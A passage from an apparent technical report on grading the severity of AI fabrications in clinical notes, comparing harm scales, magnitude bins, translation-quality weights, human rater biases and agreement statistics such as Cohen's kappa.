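P = 1 − 0.98ⁿ − n × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹

For 10 notes this is 1.6 percent, and for 100 notes it is about 60 percent. The chance of two deaths would be much lower, since most people who take a drug they are allergic to survive. Still, a fault that is very unlikely to reach two patients in a small clinic may well reach two in a large hospital, even though the text of each note is the same. A grader cannot work this out from a set of test notes alone, because she also needs to know how many notes the product will write and how long the fault is likely to last before someone fixes it.

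It is therefore better to grade outputs and faults separately. For an output, the grader assumes one patient unless the text plainly concerns more, and records the row of the table. For a fault, the evaluator first needs evidence that several errors have the same cause, which she can look for by rerunning the consultation with the allergy phrased differently, or with another drug, and checking whether the false line recurs. She then estimates how many patients the fault could reach and applies the full table. Anyone who later combines severity with likelihood must avoid counting the repetitions twice, as more patients and as a higher probability.

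### Where other scales put the top

Pharmacists and hospitals in the United States often classify medication errors with an index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, known as NCC MERP. It has nine categories, lettered A to I, based on whether the error reached a patient and what happened to her:

| Category | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error |
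| B | An error that did not reach the patient |
| C | It reached the patient but did no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring, or treatment to prevent harm |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or lengthened one |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to keep her alive |
| I | Death |

One death is enough for the top category, and the number of patients harmed doesn't affect the category. The categories are also easier to apply than "severe injury", because a medical record will usually show whether a patient stayed in hospital or needed resuscitation. But the index measures harm that has occurred. The false allergy line would be a B if the doctor deleted it before filing, a C if the patient took penicillin and nothing happened, and an I if she died. Tests before release involve no patients, so no error could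 be graded higher than B. An evaluator can still use the categories by asking graders which one would be reasonably likely if a doctor relied on the note.

The prescription benchmark RxScribe assigns each invention to a medication, clinical or administrative tier based only on the field where it appears, so grading requires no judgement about outcomes. Somil and colleagues call inventions in the clinical tier "clinically misleading" and those in the administrative tier "wrong, not dangerous". A program can apply these tiers without a human or model judge and will give the same answer every time.

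The drawback of this consistency is that some dangerous errors are misclassified. The benchmark puts allergies in the clinical tier, below medications, and it counts a clinical entry as fabricated only if the page left that field blank or if the entry is an invented lab test. If a prescription recorded a penicillin allergy and the model transcribed it as "none", the error would lower the model's accuracy score but would not appear in any fabrication tier. An invented family history of asthma would count, so the benchmark would treat it as more severe than the missed allergy. The medication tier counts only invented drugs and wrong active ingredients, so it would normally exclude a misread dose of a real drug, even though Somil and colleagues open their paper with the danger of reading a dose of 50 as 500.

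The benchmark also puts any field that nobody has assigned to a tier into the administrative tier by default. This prevents a new field from accidentally inflating the medication figures. But if someone added a pregnancy field and forgot to classify it, every fabrication there would count as harmless. It would be safer to set unclassified fields aside until a clinician had looked at them.

California law sets a much higher threshold for "catastrophic." Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, regulates developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical,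 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

A fabrication in a medical record fits none of these descriptions, however many people it harms. Deaths spread over a year of separate consultations might not count as a single incident either. The law and the hospital standards address different dangers. Weapons and cyberattacks are central to the California definition, whereas TEWV may exclude functions from a clinical safety assessment if they would be harmful only when someone used them maliciously.

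| Event | NHS table | NCC MERP | Senate Bill 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient dies after a false allergy line | Major | I | Too few people |
| Two patients die from the same fault | Catastrophic | I for each | Too few people |
| Sixty patients die from an invented dose in a shared protocol | Catastrophic | I for each | Enough people, but probably not in a way the law covers |

A company could truthfully report that its model poses no catastrophic risk under the California definition while a hospital using the same model logs a catastrophic hazard. For single outputs, the top level should begin at one death or one permanent, life-changing injury, as it nearly does in the medication index. An evaluator may prefer another name for that level, because many readers will associate "catastrophic" with mass casualties. If she keeps the word, she should state the threshold wherever she reports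 the rate.

### Writing a definition that graders can apply

A level definition needs a criterion that a grader can check. The NHS table uses phrases such as "severe injury" and "the short term" without specifying how severe or how long. RDaSH is more concrete about one kind of harm, defining a minor injury at work as one that requires more than three days off. Such a criterion can be crude, since people with the same injury take different amounts of time off, but two graders can at least argue about the same fact. The criterion in the clinical-note study, whether a sentence would change what the doctor did next, is also fairly practical because a doctor can usually tell. But it puts a wasted appointment and a fatal prescription in the same category.

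Anchor examples, which are cases that clearly belong at a level, help graders interpret the criterion. They are most useful when each is paired with a similar case that belongs just below. For the false allergy line, the two cases could differ only in what the patient told the doctor. If she said that penicillin once made her throat close up, the line could kill her, whereas if she said it gave her a mild rash, another rash is more likely. Without such a pair, one grader might treat every false allergy line as potentially fatal while another treats hardly any that way.

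Graders also need a rule for borderline cases, and the choice of rule can move an error by several levels. TEWV points out that almost any fault in health software could lead to a death in extraordinary circumstances, so it tells staff to judge the typical, real-world harm. This prevents inflated grades but may give too little weight to rare, severe outcomes. Suppose the transcript says only that the patient is allergic to penicillin. The typical result of giving her the drug might be a rash, which the NHS table would class as minor. The worst reasonably likely result is a life-threatening reaction, which would be classed as considerable if she recovered quickly and major if she died. A scale for finding the most dangerous fabrications should use the worst reasonably likely outcome, because many of them would look harmless if graded by their typical outcome.

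The rule must also specify whether to count the checks that normally catch errors. TEWV's initial estimate accounts for the controls already present in the care setting, which might include a pharmacist who asks about allergies when filling a prescription. The doctors in the clinical-note study assumed that nobody corrected the error. TEWV's approach describes a single workplace more accurately, but the study's approach is better for comparing models because the grades don't depend on how careful the pharmacist is.

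Finally, the definition has to state the unit being graded. Asgari and colleagues counted sentences, so "no known allergies and no current medicines" would be one hallucination even if both halves were false. Graders using their harm table also have to judge how many patients an error affects, which they can't do without knowing whether to consider the sentence alone or every note with the same fault.

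For an AI scribe, a top level that meets these requirements might look like this:

| Part of the definition | Wording |
|---|---|
| Criterion | A doctor who relied on the claim could give or withhold treatment in a way that is reasonably likely to kill the patient or leave her with a permanent, life-changing incapacity. |
| Anchor example | "No known drug allergies", when the patient said that penicillin had made her throat close up. |
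| Example just below | The same line, when the patient said that penicillin had given her a mild rash. |
| Borderline rule | Assume that the next doctor has never met the patient and that nobody corrects the note. Choose the worst outcome that is reasonably likely given the transcript. If the transcript leaves the danger unclear, choose the higher level and record the doubt. |
| Unit | One claim in one note, affecting one patient unless the note plainly concerns others. Log repeated faults separately. |

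Under this definition, the false allergy line in the consultation note is a borderline case, because the transcript records that the patient is allergic to penicillin but not how she reacts. The borderline rule places it at the top level, and recording the doubt lets someone recalculate the severe rate later without the uncertain cases. The invented family history of asthma falls below the top level because it is unlikely to lead a doctor to a fatal decision by itself. The clinic's name also falls below it, since it could qualify only through an improbable chain of events, which the rule excludes.

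## Setting magnitude bins and weights

Some fabrications can be measured by size. If an AI scribe invents a dose, an evaluator can compare it with the right one, and if a model invents a figure in a company's accounts, she can calculate the error in dollars. To grade such errors, she divides the range of sizes into levels, called magnitude bins. To give a whole system a single score, she must also decide how many points to deduct for an error at each level. Either choice can change which of two products looks safer.

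### Where to cut a continuous quantity

Suppose a doctor prescribes 10 mg of a drug, and three notes record the dose as 11 mg, 20 mg and 100 mg. The recorded doses are 1.1, 2 and 10 times the prescribed dose, so the errors are 10, 100 and 900 percent.

The simplest method is bins of equal width, which work when each extra unit does about the same harm, as with hours of wasted staff time. Bins that each start at ten times the previous bin's starting value suit quantities that range from very small to enormous, such as financial losses. The evaluator can also place a boundary where someone would act differently, such as where a pharmacist would stop and phone the doctor.

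| Recorded dose | Equal steps (cuts at 300% and 600%) | Tenfold steps (cuts at 10%, 100% and 1,000%) | What a pharmacist might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 mg | Under 300% | 10% to under 100% | Dispense it |
| 20 mg | Under 300% | 100% to under 1,000% | Phone the doctor first |
| 100 mg | 600% or more | 100% to under 1,000% | Refuse to dispense it |

The equal steps group the doubled dose with the trivial error, and the tenfold steps group it with the potentially fatal one. Only the pharmacist's decisions separate all three errors, but these decisions depend on the drug. Doubling 500 mg of the antibiotic amoxicillin gives 1 g, which doctors also prescribe, whereas doubling a dose of digoxin, a heart drug with a narrow safety margin, can poison a patient. An evaluator who tests many drugs therefore needs default cuts and a pharmacist's list of exceptions.

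Percentages also understate the error when a recorded dose is too low. A note that records 1 mg instead of 10 mg is off by only 90 percent, which looks milder than a doubling (100 percent), although a tenth of the right dose of a blood thinner could leave a patient unprotected against a stroke. Dividing the larger dose by the smaller one is better, because a tenfold error then scores 10 in either direction.

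The cuts should also avoid round numbers, because errors cluster there. A misplaced decimal point changes a dose by a factor of exactly 10, and confusing "once daily" with "twice daily" changes the daily dose by a factor of exactly 2. Suppose 1,000 notes contain 40 wrong doses, of which 25 are off by 10 percent, 12 by a factor of 2 and 3 by a factor of 10. The rate of severe errors is 3 per 1,000 notes if "severe" means off by more than a factor of 2, but 15 per 1,000 if it means off by at least a factor of 2. Cuts at factors of 1.5 and 5 would separate the three groups, with none on a boundary.

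### The boundaries in MIL-STD-882E

Engineers who work on American weapons and vehicles classify hazards with the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. Apart from its criteria for environmental damage, its four severity categories are:

| Category | Injury or illness | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
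| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost working day | Under $100,000 |

An accident needs to meet only one of a category's criteria to belong in it. The money column uses tenfold steps, and its wording specifies which category a loss of exactly $1 million belongs in. The injury column, like the NCC MERP index, uses events that someone can look up.

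The money boundaries are partly conventional. The previous edition set the threshold for "catastrophic" at $1 million, and the 2012 edition raised it, so a $5 million accident dropped from catastrophic to critical. Anyone comparing the number of catastrophic accidents before and after the change would have to regrade the older ones. The version now in force is an amendment, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), so an evaluator who borrows the 2012 figures should check them against it.

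Some of the injury boundaries would work badly for consultation notes. If a false allergy line sends one patient to intensive care for two weeks and she recovers fully, the harm is graded marginal, the same as an injury that causes one missed day of work, because a temporary injury is critical only when it may put at least three people in hospital. A single death is enough for "catastrophic", unlike in the NHS harm table, but the category has no upper limit, so one death and 100 deaths get the same grade. An evaluator whose system writes protocols for whole hospitals might want to add bins starting at 10 and 100 deaths.

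The table also puts a death in the same row as a loss of $10 million. Engineers use the row only to decide how seriously to take a hazard, so it doesn't imply that the Department of Defense values a life at $10 million. But if someone later gives every catastrophic event the same number of points, a death and a $10 million loss will count equally in the score.

### How a cut changes the reported rate

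A test with invented microbes shows how much a single cutoff can matter. For *Understanding Fabrication*, researchers at Helmholtz HZI, a German infection-research centre, made up 200 names, ranging from the obviously fake, such as Crimson Horizon, to proper-looking Latin, such as *Luminaricella splendens*. They asked language models about each one. A model could decline to answer or claim limited, moderate or extensive knowledge. Since none of the organisms exist, declining was the right response.

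Helmholtz HZI's *Score Calculation* reports the results for 57 models with two different cuts:

| Answers counted as hallucinations | Lowest rates | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or extensive knowledge | 0 to 0.5% | About 65% |
| Limited, moderate or extensive knowledge | About 0.5% | About 92% |

With 200 names, 0.5 percent is one answer. The highest rate corresponds to about 130 names, or about 184 when limited answers count, although the two rows may have different models at the top. For any one model, the difference between the two rates is the share of names for which it gave a limited-knowledge answer.

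The better cutoff depends on how the answers are used. If a biologist reads them, "limited" may prompt her to check whether the organism exists. If a program copies every answer into a database, "limited" creates a false entry just as "extensive" does, so it should count.

The cut can also reverse a ranking. Consider two imaginary models, X and Y, that take the same test:

| | Declines | Claims limited knowledge | Claims extensive knowledge | Rate without limited answers | Rate with limited answers |
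|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 150 | 0 | 50 | 25% | 25% |
| Model Y | 50 | 150 | 0 | 0% | 75% |

Model Y looks perfect with one cut and three times as bad as X with the other. A points system doesn't require a cut. The Helmholtz researchers give 3 points for declining, 2 for a limited answer, 1 for a moderate one and 0 for an extensive one, and average the points over all the names. X and Y then both score 2.25. They tie because each step down the scale counts equally, so three answers claiming limited knowledge lose as many points as one claiming extensive knowledge. Someone worried about confident inventions would reject that weighting.

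### Weights from translation assessment

Translation companies had to weigh errors of different severity long before language models, because a repair manual may contain both a missing comma and a dangerous instruction. In 1997 the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) set up a task force to compare the quality of translated service information for cars. The task force's proposal led to the standard SAE J2450, an early shared system of weights. *Deploying the SAE J2450 Translation Quality Metric in MT Projects* (Schütz, 1999) describes the procedure. A grader put each error into one of eight classes, such as a wrong term, an omission or a misspelling. She then marked it as serious or minor and gave it a weight from 1 (minimal consequences for the repair) to 5 (very serious).

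When Schütz adapted the system for machine translation, its weights came to measure two different things. He gave every misspelling by a translation program the highest weight because it pointed to a fault that the developers needed to fix. He also counted it as a serious error when a translation put a warning or precondition after the step it applied to, because a mechanic might get hurt. Adding these weights together mixes the developers' workload with the danger to the mechanic, so the total doesn't measure either one.

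SAE International issued the J2450 standard in 2001. Its *J2450_201608 Translation Quality Metric* (2016) lists the standard as "stabilized", a status for mature standards that SAE doesn't expect to change. SAE warns that the metric ignores style and so doesn't suit marketing material or owner's manuals.

Many translators and researchers now use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that a European research project published in 2014. According to *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (2024), MQM's designers meant it for both human and machine translation from the start. W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines its severity levels by an error's effect on the usability of the text. The default points for each level have changed since the early versions. The table shows the current ones from *Preliminary Stage*, an MQM tutorial that calls the top level "severe" instead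 of "critical".

| Level | Meaning | Early default | Current default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A change or preference that isn't an error | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | The text is still fully usable | 1 | 1 |
| Major | The reader can't recover the meaning, but harm is unlikely | 10 | 5 |
| Critical | The error alone makes the text unfit for its purpose | 100 | 25 |

These boundaries are based on what a publisher can do with a text that contains the error. A publisher can leave a minor error in place, has to fix a major one before release, and can't use a text that contains even one critical error. For example, it is a critical error if a manual for an industrial centrifuge changes a limit of 2 pounds to 2 kilograms. The new limit is about 2.2 times the correct one, so a user who followed it could wreck the machine or injure herself.

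MQM's basic formula divides the penalty points by the length of the text:

score = 1 − (penalty points / number of words)

A 500-word translation with three minor and two major errors gets 23 penalty points under the early defaults, for a score of 95.4 percent. Under the current defaults, it gets 13 points and scores 97.4 percent. Scores from the two periods are comparable only if they are recalculated from the error counts.

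Dividing by length also dilutes the worst errors. If a critical error carries 25 points, one such error lowers the score of a 500-word text by 5 percentage points but the score of a 5,000-word manual by only 0.5. An otherwise perfect manual with a lethal instruction in it would score 99.5 percent and easily clear a pass mark of 95 percent, even though a critical error by definition makes it unfit for use. Dividing the errors in a set of medical notes by the number of sentences causes the same problem.

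### Where the 5 and the 25 come from

Many researchers in machine translation take their weights from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), in which professional translators marked errors in the output of leading systems. Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of a minor error at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one, and resampled the data for each weight to see whether the systems stayed in the same order. They found that a weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart, which does not mean that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one.

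Freitag and colleagues reserved their 25-point penalty for passages too garbled for anyone to mark the individual errors, so it doesn't measure danger. Minor punctuation errors received 0.1. A fluent sentence that doubled a weight limit would normally have received a 5-point penalty, the same as an ungrammatical one. They dropped the critical level because they expected graders of general texts to disagree about what was critical. That reason is much weaker for an AI scribe, because the evaluator can specify the setting in her instructions.

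Papers from 2026 still use these weights but score critical errors differently. *REBEAL* (2026) follows Freitag and colleagues and counts any critical error as major, which is 5 points. *LQM* (2026) gives it 25 points and divides by the number of words, so one critical error reduces any sentence of 25 words or fewer to the minimum score of zero. *MITRA-Swarm* (2026) also gives it 25 points, as part of "the standard weights" in its prompt to a language-model judge, but subtracts the points from 100 regardless of length, so four critical errors bring a translation to zero and further ones don't change the score. Anyone who reports "MQM scores" should therefore state the weights, how critical errors are scored, and any lower limit on the score.

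WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems, has largely moved its human grading to a simpler method, *Error Span Annotation* (2024), which has only two severity levels, minor and major. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports using it for all but two language pairs, which kept MQM, and WMT (2026) planned to use a version of it again. Two levels may be enough to rank good translation systems, but they would be a poor choice for finding severe fabrications, because a confusing sentence and a fatal dose can both be rated major.

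### Ordered levels are not evenly spaced

Severity levels rank errors but don't show how much worse one is than another. Numbering the levels 1 to 4 doesn't change this, because the numbers only give the order. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) rates errors from 1, a slight change of wording with no effect on clarity, to 4, a substantial distortion, and scores a passage by adding up its ratings. Four harmless changes of wording therefore count as much as one distortion that makes the translation unfaithful.

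The same score can mean different severities on different scales. In *FACET*, a 3 is a major error, meaning the error misleads the reader. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a five-point scale on which a 3 is minor and major errors start at 4.

Any set of rising weights fits the same order, and different sets can reverse a comparison. Suppose an evaluator tests two AI scribes on 1,000 outputs each. System A makes 20 minor errors, 2 major ones and no critical ones. System B makes 5 minor errors, 1 major one and 1 critical one. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, the penalties are

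A: 20 × 1 + 2 × 5 + 0 × 25 = 30

B: 5 × 1 + 1 × 5 + 1 × 25 = 35

so A looks better. If the critical weight is 10 instead of 25, A still gets 30 points but B gets 20, so B looks better.

| Weights (minor/major/critical) | System A | System B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2/3, evenly spaced | 24 | 10 | B |
| 1/5/5, critical scored as major | 30 | 15 | B |
| 1/5/10 | 30 | 20 | B |
| 1/5/25, current MQM defaults | 30 | 35 | A |
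| 1/10/100, early MQM defaults | 40 | 115 | A |

If minor errors count for 1 point and major errors for 5, the systems tie when a critical error counts for 20. The choice between them therefore depends on whether one critical error is worse than 20 minor ones. A hospital manager can answer that more easily than she can judge whether 25 is a reasonable weight.

An evaluator can check in advance whether the weights matter. She counts the errors at each level or above, which gives 22, 2 and 0 for system A and 7, 2 and 1 for system B. If *N₁*, *N₂* and *N₃* are these counts and *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃* are the weights, the penalty is

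w₁N₁ + (w₂ − w₁)N₂ + (w₃ − w₂)N₃

As long as the weights rise with severity, none of the multipliers is negative. If all three of one system's counts are equal to or lower than the other's, it can't score worse under any such weights. Here A has more errors overall and B has more critical ones, so which system scores worse depends on the weights.

### When to keep the counts separate

With weights of 1, 5 and 25, a single critical error accounts for 25 of system B's 35 points. That is appropriate if critical errors really are that bad, but it makes the score depend heavily on luck. Suppose B's true rate is one critical error per 1,000 outputs and the errors occur independently. A fresh sample of 1,000 would contain no critical errors about 37 percent of the time, one about 37 percent of the time, and two or more about 26 percent of the time. If the other errors stayed the same, B would score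 10 with no critical errors and 60 with two. B's error score could therefore be a third of A's or twice A's without any change in the system.

A lower weight for critical errors would make the score steadier but would also hide the errors that matter most. This is the drawback of choosing weights for stable rankings, as Freitag and colleagues did. Their method makes sense for comparing the general quality of translation systems, but a score that is stable because it almost ignores fatal errors is of little use for assessing those errors in medical notes.

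A sum also implies that enough small errors are as bad as one large one. With the current MQM defaults, 26 wrong clinic names carry a larger total penalty than one false allergy line. Raising the critical weight to 100 only raises that number to 101. If a hospital considers a false allergy line worse than any number of wrong clinic names, no weight is high enough, and the evaluator should keep critical errors out of the sum.

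She can then set a separate limit for critical errors and use a weighted score only to compare the systems that meet it. If the limit is zero per 1,000 outputs, system B fails because of its single critical error, regardless of its other errors, though one error is weak evidence of its true rate. Separate counts also let users apply their own weights, which they can't do if only the score of 35 is published.

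Weighted sums are still useful where errors are common and fairly similar in harm. A developer comparing 50 versions of a prompt can usually rank them by a weighted total of minor and major errors, provided she reads the critical errors herself. She should also set the bins and weights before she sees any results. Otherwise, the maker of system A could choose weights of 1/5/25, the maker of system B could choose 1/5/10, and each could claim to have the safer product from the same error counts.

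## Grading with human raters

After an evaluator sets the levels and weights, raters apply them to real outputs. Raters need the expertise to recognise a dangerous error, but staying alert through hundreds of harmless notes to catch one may be harder. In experiments, people miss a larger share of events when those events are rare, and they sometimes also start to count milder things as examples.

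### Choosing, training and checking raters

The expertise a rater needs depends on the task. Any careful reader can see that "no known drug allergies" contradicts a transcript in which the patient reports a penicillin allergy, but it takes a doctor or pharmacist to judge what penicillin might do to that patient. An evaluator can save money by having trained lay readers mark every unsupported claim and paying clinicians to grade only those. The clinicians should also check a random sample of the unmarked claims, because the lay readers may have wrongly accepted some of them.

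Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, built a tool that lets physicians grade the type and the risk of a hallucination separately. A physician reads a model's answer about a published case report, highlights any passage that looks hallucinated, and picks the type of hallucination from one menu and a risk level from another. The levels run from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic) and come from the harm table of Asgari and colleagues. With separate menus, researchers can tell when two physicians agree that a passage is invented but disagree about its danger. The tool also saves each grade under the physician's ID, so researchers can check later whether a particular physician is unusually strict.

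Raters should first grade the anchor examples, including the pairs on either side of a boundary, and discuss any they got wrong. The evaluator then tests them on new cases with known grades, because a rater who has memorised the anchors may still misapply the rule.

During the real grading, two raters should grade each output without seeing each other's answers. Many projects are less strict. For *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 4,695 medical test cases with planted traps, 60 licensed physicians reviewed scoring criteria that a language model had written. One physician recorded whether the criteria matched the trap, another checked that verdict, and two more stepped in if the first two disagreed. This is a reasonable way to clean up a test set, but a physician who sees a colleague's verdict may be inclined to accept it, so the two will probably agree more often than if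 they worked independently.

A third person usually settles disagreements, as in the clinical-note study. The evaluator should keep the original grades as well as the final ones, because she needs the originals to calculate agreement. She should also check whether most disagreements concern the same boundary between grades. If they do, the definition is probably the problem, and rewriting it will help more than further adjudication.

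The person running the grading also needs to check for drift, a gradual change in how a rater applies the scale. She can mix the same 40 borderline outputs into the first and last weeks of grading. If a rater calls 10 of them severe in the first week and 18 in the last, his standard has probably changed, and someone should regrade his later work.

### Why people miss rare errors

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find a tool in cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The rarer the tool was, the more often they missed it:

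| Displays that contained a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it also affects experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, studied specialists who read mammograms. The researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, according to the news report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Radiologists there missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed only 12 percent (WBUR, 2011). Wolfe told WBUR, a radio station, that the 30 percent did not measure the hospital's performance, because the researchers had deliberately chosen many difficult cases. The comparison between the two settings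 is more informative, although a laboratory session differs from a working day in more than the proportion of cases with cancer.

People are also more likely to miss the kinds of targets that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. If severe fabrications appear in 1 percent of notes, any particular kind, such as an invented dose of a blood thinner, may be far rarer.

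Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people get used to answering "absent" and respond too quickly, so letting them correct themselves prevents many misses. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, accept this for easy searches but point to later work in which corrections didn't help with harder ones. People may also stop searching sooner, or want stronger evidence before they call something a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses to mind wandering.

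Looking for a tool in a picture is quite different from comparing a note with a transcript. The nearest evidence on written material is Sawyer and Hancock's email experiment, as described by the security company Kaspersky. Each participant received a set of emails of which 1, 5 or 20 percent were malicious, and people found the malicious emails harder to spot when they were rarer. The experiment had only 33 participants, all students.

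The proposed causes could plausibly affect readers as well. A doctor who has read 80 notes without finding a serious error may stop looking up every line in the transcript, or may check it while thinking about something else. So the effect probably runs in the same direction for text, but its size may differ, and the 30 percent miss rate for tools shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how often doctors miss severe fabrications.

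### Why the idea of "severe" can widen

People can also become too ready to flag something when it is rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 percent to 6 percent. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while students for whom the share stayed at 50 percent did not.

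The effect was hard to prevent. It still appeared when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become less common, when they told students to answer consistently, and when they also offered $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, the students' idea of blue narrowed.

One of the seven experiments used text. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. At first, a third of the proposals were unethical, as rated by a separate group of people. For half the students, that share then fell in steps to about 4 percent, and by the end these students were rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching.

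This experiment is fairly close to grading single claims for severity. The proposals averaged about 25 words, roughly the length of a sentence in a consultation note, and the students judged how bad each proposal was without having to search for the proposals themselves. But the students were not experts and had no written criterion for "unethical". Raters with a precise definition and anchor examples might drift less.

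Ordinary rater training could cause this kind of drift. If half the training cases are severe but only 1 percent of the real ones are, the rater sees the same sort of drop as the students did. The effect could also hide progress. If a developer halves the rate of severe errors and the same raters then grade the new version, they may start grading milder errors as severe and report little improvement. The developer can avoid this by shuffling outputs from both versions into one batch, so that raters apply the same standard to both.

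### When to expect each effect

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tried to explain in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* why rarity makes people flag fewer items in some experiments and more in others. They repeated the dot task online, cutting the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 percent. Each participant did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without. When blue dots became rare, participants called fewer dots blue if they were getting feedback and more if they weren't.

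Lyu and colleagues suggest that people monitor whatever information they have. When targets are rare, most mistakes are false alarms because there are so many non-targets. People who get feedback see these false alarms pile up and become more reluctant to answer "yes", while people without feedback notice only that they keep answering "no", suspect that they have become too strict, and relax their standard.

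A second experiment, in which 48 people sorted rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who had done the task with feedback first kept the cautious standard they had just learned and did not widen their definition afterwards. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study of fingerprint examiners. When matches were rare, the examiners missed more of them with feedback, but they showed neither effect without it. Expertise may therefore give some protection, though fingerprint comparison is only one task.

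Raters of model output seldom get feedback, since nobody yet knows the right answers. On this account, they should be more likely to widen their definition than to miss cases. But feedback can't be the whole explanation. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people who searched for a rare letter T among Ls without feedback still found a smaller share of the Ts than when the researchers added extra trials with targets.

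The type of task probably also affects which mistakes raters make. A rater who reads a whole note looking for anything dangerous is more likely to miss errors. If she instead receives a series of marked errors and decides whether each is severe, the bigger danger is that her definition of "severe" will shift. No experiment on model-written notes has confirmed this division, but it is a sensible guide to what an evaluator should check at each stage.

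Raters can miss some severe fabrications and grade milder errors as severe in the same project, and the two mistakes can cancel out in the total. Suppose 10 of 1,000 notes contain a severe fabrication. The raters miss 3 of them and grade 3 notes with milder errors as severe. They report 10 severe notes, or 1 percent, which is the correct prevalence. But 3 of the notes on their list don't belong there, and a developer who studies the list won't see the 3 they missed.

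### Cohen's kappa

Raters of rare events agree most of the time simply because most outputs are harmless. Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 1,000 outputs as severe, and 5 of the flagged outputs are the same:

| | B: severe | B: not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: severe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: not severe | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

They agree on 990 outputs, or 99.0 percent, which sounds excellent. But if they had each flagged 10 outputs at random, they would still have agreed on about 98 percent. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

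κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each rater flags 1 percent of outputs, so by chance they would both flag an output with probability 0.01 × 0.01 and both pass it with probability 0.99 × 0.99. That gives

pₑ = 0.0001 + 0.9801 = 0.9802

κ = (0.9900 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these raters reach about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

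Statisticians have long argued about whether kappa is misleading when cases are rare. The critics' complaint is that kappa can fall although the raters are just as good as before. Take two raters who each catch 80 percent of severe cases and wrongly flag 2 percent of the others, like the grader in the clinic example at the start of this report, and assume that their mistakes are independent:

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa | Chance that the other rater confirms a flag |
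|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.63 | 78% |
| 1% | 96% | 0.22 | 24% |

The raters' skill is the same in both rows, but kappa falls by almost two thirds. Someone who compared the two values might wrongly conclude that the second project had hired worse raters.

The last column shows that precision falls as severe cases become rarer, so the drop in kappa reflects a real loss of reliability in the flags. Kappa describes how reliable the flags are in a particular sample, but it is a poor way to compare raters who worked on samples with different proportions of severe cases. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are better for that, although an evaluator needs cases with known answers to measure them.

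One alternative, positive agreement, counts only flags. It is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both raters, or 10 divided by 20 (50 percent) in the worked example. Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, treats chance agreement as 50 percent whatever the prevalence, so its formula simplifies to 2pₒ − 1. Gwet's AC1 calculates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of outputs that the raters flag. The table applies each measure to the worked example and to a case in which the raters again flag 10 outputs each but share none.

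| Measure | 5 flags in common | No flags in common |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| Positive agreement | 50% | 0% |
| PABAK | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

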